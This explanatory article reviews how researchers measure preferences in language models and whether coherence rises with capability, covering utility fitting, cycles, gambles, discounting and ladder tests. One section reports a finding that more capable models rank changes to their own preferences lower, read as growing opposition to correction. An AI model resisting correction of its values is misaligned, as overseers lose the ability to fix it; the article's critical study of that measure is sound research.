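# Do more capable language models hold more numerous or more entangled preferences?

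## What counts as more preferences, and as more entangled ones

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a model is asked repeatedly to choose between the same two options, on many questions it consistently picks the same one. Researchers treat this consistency as a preference, meaning a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whatever its cause. Over the past two years, several groups have measured such preferences in models of very different ability.

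The question of whether more capable models have more preferences, or more entangled ones, comes partly from the best-known of these studies, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which described the preferences of larger models as more "interconnected across a broader range of outcomes". This phrase combines a claim about how many preferences a model has with a claim about how they are connected. Each claim can mean several things, and a model could have more preferences in one sense and fewer in another.

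The meaning and analysis of "preference" vary from one discipline to the next, and in ordinary speech the word suggests liking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). The behavioural definition leaves liking out. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) takes no position on whether models have experiences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) is more cautious still. It claims only that a model behaves as if it had an ordering of the options, and makes no claim about the mechanism.

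### Asking a model to choose

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, questions that offer two options and require the model to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

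A model can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each piece of text at random, with some candidates more probable than others. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most questions ten times and recorded how the answers split. Other researchers read the probabilities of the two answer letters directly.

Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first, or second, regardless of its content. This is called position bias. A model that always answers "A" will pick the kayak when the kayak comes first and lower poverty when that comes first. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers gives such a model a fifty-fifty split, which is fair because its answer doesn't depend on what the options are.

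A fifty-fifty split is still ambiguous. The model may be indifferent, or it may have no ranking of the two options at all, which decision theorists call a preferential gap. In principle, adding ten dollars to one option separates the two cases. An indifferent chooser should now take that option, whereas a chooser with a gap may still have no preference. A plain forced choice does not make that distinction. The experiment in *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect models' behaviour, also lets the model decline the tasks. The researchers fix the utility of declining at zero, which gives every task a common point of comparison.

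Mazeika and colleagues' question elicits a stated preference, which is what a model says it would prefer when nothing follows from its answer. A revealed preference is what it picks when it must then carry out its choice. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen, and *Social Priors* uses the same design, with a prompt that begins "Pick one task to complete." This design is stricter but covers fewer kinds of choice. A model can sort a list or answer a question in a chat, but it cannot reduce global poverty, so researchers can study only stated preferences about outcomes of that sort.

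### From choices to utilities

A model's choices are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If the choices meet both conditions, one number per outcome, its utility, can represent them all, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. This is impossible if the preferences form a cycle. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

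Actual choices vary when the same comparison is repeated, so researchers fit a random utility model. It assigns each option one utility and adds new random noise to both options at each comparison, and the option with the higher total is the one chosen. Most of this literature uses one of two versions.

Mazeika and colleagues use the model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell-shaped spread of utility with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that A beats B is

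P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues use, has a single number u for each outcome and a slightly different noise curve:

P(A beats B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

In a made-up example, a fall in global poverty has a utility of 2, the kayak 1 and ten dollars 0. For Thurstone's model, the example uses these utilities as the means and sets every variance to 1.

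| Comparison | Difference in utility | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower poverty beats kayak | 1 | 73% | 76% |
| Kayak beats ten dollars | 1 | 73% | 76% |
| Lower poverty beats ten dollars | 2 | 88% | 92% |

Only the differences between utilities matter, so utilities of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same table. In Thurstone's version, the variances matter too. If the model's choices about kayaks were erratic, so that the kayak's variance were 7 instead of 1, the chance that it chooses lower poverty over the kayak would drop from 76 to 64 percent with the means unchanged.

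In practice, researchers start from the observed choices and search for the utilities that make those choices most likely. Wang and colleagues then convert the utilities they find to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Because the choices are noisy, a model that answers each of the three Bradley–Terry comparisons once will produce a cycle about 13 percent of the time, even though its answers all come from a single ranking. Coin flips would produce one 25 percent of the time. Tripling the three utilities lowers the model's figure to below half a percent without changing the ranking. It increases only preference strength, meaning how far the probability of a choice lies from fifty-fifty. A model with fewer cycles may therefore have better-ordered preferences or just stronger ones.

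### Two senses of "more numerous"

With 500 outcomes there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. The most literal count of a model's preferences is the number of those pairs on which it has a definite preference.

That count depends on a cut-off. In the Bradley–Terry column above, a threshold of 70 percent gives three definite preferences and a threshold of 80 percent gives one. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by averaging preference strength, which they compute from the fitted utilities instead of the raw answers to keep position bias out. The three probabilities in the column are 23, 23 and 38 points from 50 percent, so their average strength is 28 points. The raw total also depends on the researcher's list, because adding a 501st outcome creates 500 new pairs for any model. Models can be compared only on the same list, using either the share of pairs with a definite preference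 or the average preference strength.

One can also count the independent rankings behind the choices. If there is only one ranking, a single utility for each of the 500 outcomes determines the preference in all 124,750 pairs. Given noise-free answers, a researcher could sort all 500 outcomes with fewer than 4,000 well-chosen comparisons and infer the other 120,000 or so. Counted this way, the model has one ordering, and its pairwise preferences follow from it.

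But a model might also switch between rankings, judging jokes by their wordplay on some occasions and by their absurdity on others. Chawla and colleagues summarise such mixtures with an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. It equals one when the model always uses the same ranking, and two when it uses two rankings equally often.

The number of definite preferences and the number of rankings can move in opposite directions. Suppose a weak model ranks the 500 outcomes in one order half the time and in exactly the reverse order the other half. Its answers split fifty-fifty on every pair, so it has two rankings and no definite preferences. A stronger model that always uses the first order has one ranking and 124,750 definite preferences. Whether the stronger model has more preferences therefore depends on which count is used.

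The weak model is also hard to distinguish from one that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes, because its answers to each pair split exactly as that model's would. Telling them apart would take further evidence, such as whether several answers within one conversation are consistent with each other.

### Three senses of "entangled"

A model's choices constrain one another if they follow a common ranking. If the model prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to ten dollars, the ranking requires it to prefer the horse to the ten dollars. If further training raised the utility of the horse, the model would become more likely to choose it in all 499 comparisons that involve it. Researchers test for this structure by fitting utilities to some of the pairs and checking how often those utilities predict the model's choices on the rest. They can also sample triples of outcomes and count how often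 the preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, call values coherent when a choice in one situation helps to predict the choice in another, which is a stricter standard than a good fit to a fixed list. They test this by improving an option. A model that prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, still choose A when A has more of whatever made it attractive.

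Mazeika and colleagues' remark, which they attached to a chart of transitivity and completeness, is closest to the sense of entanglement as a common ranking. If outcomes are drawn as dots and each definite preference as an arrow between two of them, a model with more definite preferences has more arrows, so its dots are more connected almost by definition. Preferences that are "interconnected" in this sense can still form a single, simple ranking.

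Another form of entanglement is context-dependence, the degree to which a preference changes with the task or text around the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) separate the specific question, such as which of two countries has better vibes, from the deployment context, the larger task in which the question comes up. A model might choose Brazil over Switzerland while drafting a vlog script, but Switzerland over Brazil when asked the question on its own. They give a model the same pairs under a neutral prompt and in four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script) and compare the resulting rankings. They also need to know how much rankings shift when only the phrasing or the random draw changes, because a shift of that size between contexts would not be evidence of context-dependence.

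A model's preferences can depend on context and still be orderly within each context. For example, a model could have one perfectly consistent ranking for news articles and a different one for Reddit posts. A researcher who pooled the answers would see weak preferences, and perhaps cycles, that exist in neither context.

Preferences may also depend on the same representation inside the model. A model's internal activity as it processes text consists of long lists of numbers, and a direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a property of the text. A shared representation is one internal feature that several preferences depend on, so altering it changes them together. For example, a model might favour mathematics problems over data entry and polite requests over rude ones. These preferences might depend on separate features, or both might depend on a single feature that tracks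 how favourably the model rates an option. Choices alone cannot show which is the case, because two models could make the same choices through different internal processes.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, look for a shared feature with a linear probe. This is a weighted sum of the internal numbers that they fit to predict utilities:

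predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of internal numbers for a task, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a preference vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that predicts which options it will choose. A probe might predict choices without finding a feature the model uses to make them. For example, it might pick up the topic of a task and do well because the model prefers some topics. So Gilg and colleagues also try steering, in which they add the vector to the internal activity while the model runs and see whether its choices change. To test whether the model's different characters share a preference vector, they look for transfer. They take a vector from the default assistant character and check whether it also predicts and shifts choices when the model plays another character, such as a villain.

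### What "more capable" can mean

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its capability is its general ability as measured by benchmarks. The two usually rise together, but not always. In Wang and colleagues' list, Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion parameters, scores 14 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Qwen3.5 27B, with 27 billion, scores 37. Developers of closed models often don't publish parameter counts, so comparisons that include these models have to use benchmark scores. Mazeika and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Wang and colleagues switched to the index because many of their models now score close to the maximum on MMLU.

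Models also differ in post-training, the stage after they have learned to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing (pretraining). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the standard sequence: developers train the model on examples of good answers, collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, and then train it towards the kind of answer people favoured. Post-training can plausibly create or strengthen preferences in models of any size. It also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but to fit scores to the human raters' choices, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to the model's choices.

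Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, is closely correlated with capability. Of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the six with the lowest index scores all ran without reasoning, and the six with the highest all ran with it, either always or adaptively. A trend across such a set of models could come from capability, reasoning or both. Ajayi and colleagues separate the two by running the same models with reasoning on and then off.

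## How well one ranking fits a model's choices as models grow

The claim that more capable models have better-ordered preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who released their paper in February 2025 and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They tested 23 chat models, of which 18 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, and 5 are closed. The models range from 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5 0.5B) to 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All came out in 2023 or 2024, and none has a reasoning mode.

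### From answers to a ranking

The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair. Covering all 124,750 pairs would have taken about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs instead, or 7 percent, and used the early answers to decide which pairs to ask about next:

1. They compared every outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted a first set of utilities.
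2. Among the pairs they had not yet asked about, they looked for those with nearly equal estimated utilities whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. They put up to 500 of those pairs to the model and fitted all the utilities again.
4. They went on choosing pairs and refitting until they reached the planned number.

Pairs of options that a model values about equally are the most informative. Almost any model with preferences will choose a fall in poverty over an asteroid impact, whereas a choice between a kayak and a horse helps to place both in the model's ranking.

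The Thurstone model has 1,000 fitted numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The researchers tested it on randomly drawn pairs of outcomes that they had kept out of the fitting. They counted a prediction as correct if the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean.

### Confidence, cycles and fit

As a baseline, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a model that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip and ran the same procedure on it. The table compares this simulated model with GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the set. The last column gives each measure's correlation with MMLU score across the models, from −1 for a perfect downward trend to 1 for a perfect upward trend.

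| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Triples that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 |
| Held-out choices predicted | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair. The coin-flipper scores almost 59 percent because 20 flips rarely split ten to ten.

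Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle rate drops below 1 percent in the largest models, but their plot shows a base-10 logarithm of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is about 2.5 percent. Their coin-flip figure is also higher than the 25 percent expected from single flips, and they don't explain the difference. Neither problem is large enough to account for the downward trend.

Confidence alone is weak evidence of order. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that more decisive answers could still be "merely random arrangements". A model that settled each pair with a single coin flip and then always repeated that answer would have perfect confidence, yet a quarter of its triples would form cycles and no ranking could predict its held-out choices better than chance. The case for order therefore depends on how often choices form cycles and how well one ranking fits them.

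Low scores are ambiguous too. A model indifferent between all 500 outcomes wouldn't contradict itself, but it would score as badly as the baseline on every measure in the table. Small models may therefore score poorly because they have few definite preferences or because random noise obscures their ranking.

A model can score high with only a coarse sense of good and bad outcomes. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to excellent. It always prefers the outcome from the better group, and within a group its preferences are fixed but arbitrary. A fitted ranking would predict about 92 percent of its choices on random pairs, which matches GPT-4o's score, and only about 0.7 percent of random triples would form a cycle. The actual cycle test was probably harder, because the researchers drew triples from the pairs they had asked about, many of which were close.

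The held-out pairs also contain no new outcomes. Each outcome had already appeared in about 36 of the comparisons used for fitting, so the test shows whether a model's answers about a fixed list agree with one another. It can't show how the model would choose if given a new outcome, because the fit assigns utilities only to outcomes on the list. Ajayi and colleagues found that models whose choices followed a clear overall trend still often broke the order when an option improved step by step.

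The correlations also rest on fewer independent cases than there are models. Of the 33 models in the paper's full list, which is longer than the set of 23, 14 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and 9 to Meta's Llama family. Newer releases in these families tend to score higher on MMLU and also went through newer post-training, so a correlation across the whole set can't show which of the two made their choices more orderly.

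### Gambles and delayed payments

A ranking becomes more useful if it also covers uncertain outcomes. In standard decision theory, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

U(gamble) = p · U(A) + (1 − p) · U(B)

If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues included such gambles among the options, fitted their utilities from each model's choices, and measured how far each gamble's utility was from the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

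The trend was weaker (−0.68) for events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances, and in the more capable models it roughly was.

This result adds to the evidence on cycles and fit because a ranking determines only the order of the outcomes. Utilities of 0, 1 and 10 give the same order as 0, 1 and 2, but an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes has a utility of 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The Thurstone model sets the distances between utilities based on how consistently the language model chooses one outcome over another. Those distances are not guaranteed to give the right values for gambles.

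Part of the trend may have a less interesting explanation. A model that values every gamble roughly midway between its outcomes will do well on 50/50 gambles without weighing probabilities. Weaker models may also misread percentages, in which case the error reflects their arithmetic as much as their preferences.

Another experiment suggests that models' choices aren't consistent in the textbook sense. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used the sum at which each model switched to work out how steeply it discounts the future, and compared two standard curves. In exponential discounting, a payment loses the same proportion of its value with each month of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better, the value drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

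The hyperbolic curve fitted better in models with higher MMLU scores (its error correlated at −0.58 with MMLU), while the exponential curve's error showed almost no trend. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference merely because time passes. Someone who values a payment n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value will take $1,000 now over $1,050 next month, because the later payment is worth only about $955 to them. If both payments are pushed back by 24 months, the same person prefers the $1,050, because it is worth $300 to them and the $1,000 is worth about $294. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times. If the curves are right, the more capable models became more like people in this respect rather than more like an ideal agent.

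### Valuing things for what they lead to

People value some things as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the same structure in 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one of them, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. Hard work leads to promotion 70 percent of the time, and not working for it does so 20 percent of the time. If a model values the starting states only for their results, its utilities should follow this pattern:

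U(works hard) = 0.7 · U(promoted) + 0.3 · U(burnt out)

U(doesn't work hard) = 0.2 · U(promoted) + 0.8 · U(burnt out)

If promotion has a utility of 1 and burnout has a utility of −1, working hard comes to 0.4 and not working hard to −0.6. The researchers looked for the end-state values that best fitted all four utilities and measured the remaining error.

The error fell as MMLU scores rose, though this correlation (−0.56) is the weakest of the main trends. A control used implausible probabilities instead, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The error then stayed high and showed almost no relation to capability.

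They suggest this could be a sign of goal-directed planning. The control shows that the models' utilities match realistic consequences better than unrealistic ones. But a model could acquire the same utilities from human writing, which generally treats hard work as good and burnout as bad, without working out the consequences of either. A test with invented states, whose consequences the model learned only from the question, would help distinguish the two explanations.

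### Answers to open questions

All these tests rely on utilities fitted to one-letter answers. To see whether the utilities also predict longer answers, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. Separately, they computed each model's utilities for the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 36.6 percent of the time. The correlation between this rate and MMLU score was 0.87.

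This is better evidence than another set of forced choices, because the model answers in a different format. The fire is still hypothetical, so the answers are stated preferences. The agreement could also have a simpler explanation than utility, such as a tendency to pick the most famous painting in both formats. Even in the largest models, the open answer was not the option with the highest utility in up to 40 percent of cases.

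Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. Agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, while the share of open questions that the model answered with its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. They take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities after they change. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown that the training changed the utilities relevant to the open questions.

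*Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a February 2025 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, went further and described models as "optimizing for internally learned values". The forced choices support the claim that larger models rank outcomes more consistently. The claim about optimising relies mostly on the open questions, which support it only in part.

### Opposition to having their preferences changed

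Mazeika and colleagues also measured what models prefer about their own future preferences. If a model preferred outcome A to outcome B, they wrote a new outcome, a future in which the model prefers B to A. They called the gap between the utilities of A and B the severity of the reversal. They then added the reversals to the list of outcomes and refitted all the utilities.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction. The researchers score it as the correlation between how severely a change would reverse a model's preferences and the utility the model assigns to that change. A negative score means that the model tends to rank large changes to its preferences below small ones. The score fell as capability rose (its correlation with MMLU was −0.64). The researchers interpret this as more capable models being more opposed to having their values changed, but add that it doesn't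 show current models actively resisting such changes.

A model could get a strongly negative score on this measure by disfavouring bad values in any AI, with no special attachment to its own. The most severe reversals involve outcomes that are very far apart in the model's preferences. For example, a model that now prefers falling poverty to an asteroid impact would come to prefer the asteroid impact. Most people would also rank that change low, because an AI with such preferences would be dangerous. Asking the model about the same reversals in a different AI would help to show whether it is attached to its own values or disfavours bad values in any AI.

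The score also only compares large reversals with small ones, so it would be the same if the model ranked every reversal above everything else on the list. A model with a very noisy ranking would score near zero whatever it preferred about its future. Part of the trend away from zero may therefore come from more consistent answers, although greater consistency alone doesn't explain why the trend is towards opposition.

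### Rewording the question

If utilities changed whenever someone reworded the question, a good fit under one wording would mean little. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the measurement with five sorts of change:

- They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
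- They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They put the question after a long software-engineering task, complete with code and the model's proposed fix.

For each change, they correlated the new utilities with the original ones, and included randomly generated utilities for comparison. The correlations between new and original utilities were high throughout. They also followed seven outcomes through ten stages of a growing software log and found little drift. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99.

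The detailed plots of these correlations cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both in the upper part of the MMLU range. They show that these two models' rankings stay largely the same after superficial changes, but not whether rankings become more robust as models grow. Two highly correlated rankings can also order many outcomes of similar utility differently.

Most of the changes were meant to be irrelevant to the choice, such as a bug in a plotting library when the question is whether to save a child's life. A relevant instruction can have a much larger effect. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce very different rankings, and the scale trends describe its default ranking.

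Rewording the question also doesn't establish how the model interprets an outcome. The standard question presents each outcome as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so the answer depends on what the model already assumes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. They found that this caused little distortion in practice, but acknowledge that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

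### Position bias and forced answers

Even the strongest models in the study sometimes showed position bias. When neither option was a clear winner, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". In an appendix, the researchers argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was raised to $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was lowered to $1,000.

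They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in a wide range of models. That fits their explanation, but averaging would help just as much if position bias were only a distortion that hid a weak preference. The car example is more persuasive, since the bias no longer decides the choice when the stakes change. It still can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, because a jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is large enough to produce a clear preference in either case. An offer of $3,010 would be a better test.

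Forced choices may also make models look more decisive than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used a different set of questions to compare forced choices with a format that also allows the answers "depends" and "equal preference". Given those options, many models consistently chose neutral answers. The paper concludes that many of the models' preferences are weak, indeterminate or sensitive to context. Mazeika and colleagues' confidence measure can't detect this because their question rules out a neutral answer, so a model that leans slightly towards the kayak and picks it every time counts as fully confident.

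### Later uses of the method

Larger, more capable models also gave more coherent rankings in *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026), which extended the approach to 56 models, including newer ones. Ren had worked on the original study, so the two research teams overlap. The new study used conversations as the options instead of states of the world. These included a clerical task and an attempt to get round the model's safety rules. As Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers inserted two transcripts as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which "made you more happy / less sad". They then fitted Thurstone models to the answers.

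Ren and colleagues also compared these rankings with a second measure, models' ratings of single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, the average correlation between the ratings and the utilities from paired choices was 0.47, and the two agreed more closely in more capable models. A ranking that appears in both formats is less likely to be a product of the forced-choice format alone, although 0.47 leaves a good deal of disagreement.

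Williams objects to interpreting these results as pleasure and pain. The answers could also reflect a judgement about which conversation was better, or the role of an assistant that is supposed to enjoy helping. This matters less for the question of order, because a model can rank conversations consistently for any of those reasons. But it means the finding shows order in the models' answers about happiness, which may not be the same as order in their preferences.

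Wang and colleagues replicated this trend using revealed preferences. They found that preferences became both more coherent and stronger as capability rose, on new sets of options and with newer models such as Qwen3.5 27B. The trend is therefore not limited to hypothetical questions or to the original 500 outcomes.

Other researchers have reused the method without testing the effect of capability. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to education scenarios, with the same measures of accuracy and cycles. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a different list of 500 items and a simpler fit. It gives every item the same variance, so the formula becomes

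P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / (σ√2) )

with σ fixed at 1. This halves the number of fitted values, at the cost of assuming that a model is equally erratic about every item. The researchers also read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so they needed only 12,500 comparisons per model, whereas the original design required about 179,000 sampled answers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) adds a check on whether fitted utilities follow an obvious order. Its lists include saving different numbers of people from the same country or religion, or animals of the same species. Saving more should always have a higher utility than saving fewer, so the researchers correlate the number saved with the fitted utility. A model with a consistent but arbitrary ranking can do well on held-out pairs, but it would fail this check.

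## Stricter tests of consistency, and whether size or reasoning improves the results

In a study released in June 2026, Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' preferences extend beyond a fixed list of outcomes. They wrote worse and better versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and checked whether models' choices followed the improvements. The largest models were often not the most consistent. This seems to contradict the trend in the original study, but whether it does depends on what the new test measures.

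### Seven versions of one outcome

The researchers call each set of versions a ladder. One ladder is built around a human feeling happy for ten minutes, which is the fourth of its seven steps. At the first step the person feels only faint contentment, and at the seventh they feel happier than they ever have. Every step lasts ten minutes. The researchers left out sums of money, where only a number would change, and outcomes with no obvious better direction, such as growth in a religion's membership.

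Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers flagged 35 for revision. The researchers then kept a ladder only if another model, GPT-5.5, preferred the higher step in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons, put all seven steps in the right order from a shuffled list, and found no strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all three checks.

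Next, they paired every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, such as saving one alligator from death. They asked a model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. A step's win rate against a statement is the share of answers that chose the step. A ladder's seven win rates against one statement form a curve, so 100 ladders and 30 statements give 3,000 curves per model.

A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

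p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

The table shows two made-up curves, as the number of times out of 20 that a model chose the ladder's version.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

In the failing curve, the model narrowly prefers step 4 to the fixed statement and the fixed statement to step 5. If it also prefers step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison, its preferences form a cycle.

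The slides that Ajayi and colleagues published with the study show a real failure by the chat version of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the alternative was saving the alligator, the model chose the person's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7, the most intense happiness of the person's life, than at step 6.

The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better version 97.3 percent of the time. This order didn't reliably carry over when they compared the steps with something else.

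### What a pass or a failure shows

A curve can fail without containing a cycle. If a model chooses step 6 in all 20 answers and step 7 in 19, the curve fails even though the model clearly prefers both steps to the fixed statement. A cycle requires the win rate to drop from above one half to below it. The slides treat any drop as a cycle, which is too strong.

The failure rate of about 40 percent is also not comparable with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that about 2.5 percent of GPT-4o's triples formed a cycle. Each curve contains 21 pairs of steps and fails if even one pair is in the wrong order. If every failing curve had just one such pair, fewer than 2 percent of all pairs would be in the wrong order.

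A language model could fit the Thurstone formula perfectly and still fail the ladder test. Suppose step 4 has a mean utility of 2 and a variance of 1, step 5 has a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 7, and the fixed statement has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Step 5 has the higher mean, but it beats the statement only 78 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for step 4. This pattern is consistent with the Thurstone formula used in the original study, but it counts as incoherent on the ladder test.

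Random variation could also cause failures. If a model's true probabilities matched the passing row in the table and each answer were drawn independently, its curve would still fail more than half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model nearly always give the same answer to an identical prompt. They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

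A curve can also pass without rising. A model that always answers "A" gets a win rate of exactly one half at every step, so it passes all 3,000 curves. A flat curve is therefore no evidence that the model responds to the improvement, although some flat curves are reasonable, since a model might value a life above any ten minutes of happiness.

This matters most for Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent with reasoning on. Its average curves are nearly flat, and a statistical test detected an upward trend across the seven steps in only 58.0 percent of its curves, the lowest share of any configuration. At least 22 percent of its curves therefore passed without a detectable rise. By contrast, only 25.3 percent of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves passed with reasoning off, but 86.1 percent had an upward trend, so at least 60 percent rose overall and still failed. Across the 16 configurations,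 the correlation between pass rate and the share of curves with an upward trend is about −0.54, so ranking models by pass rate partly ranks them by how flat their curves are.

Taken together, the supporting measures give a more favourable picture than the pass rate:

- The test for an upward trend was positive in 77.2 percent of curves on average.
- The closest curve that only rises or only falls explained 93 percent of the variation in win rates. This measure accepts falling curves as well as rising ones, so it says more about smoothness than about direction.
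- In 95.1 percent of cases, knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. The average predictive score was 0.918, compared with 0.664 after they shuffled the steps. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to improvements but don't keep the full order. The data support that conclusion, but the paper also describes even the most capable models as significantly incoherent, which is a stronger claim.

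Flaws in the ladders may explain some of the failures. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed the check that each step changed just the intended property. The check was inconclusive for another 115, which the researchers kept unless they failed a different check. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore had inconclusive results. The researchers acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

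The pass rate also varied by topic. With reasoning off, it averaged 68 percent for ladders about life and species and 38 percent for those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest the difference arises because models reproduce the disagreements in human writing about contested subjects. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on only four ladders for the first topic and three for the second.

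### Whether larger models do better

The best evidence on size comes from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI offers in three sizes. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose the better of two steps from the same ladder.

| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning | Curves that pass | Curves with an upward trend | Direct comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
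| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |

Mini has a higher pass rate than the standard model in both modes. Two much smaller models without a reasoning mode, Ministral 3B (58.2 percent) and Llama 3.1 8B (60.0 percent), roughly match the standard model with reasoning on. The researchers conclude that coherence doesn't seem to emerge from capability. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may have made Mini more consistent.

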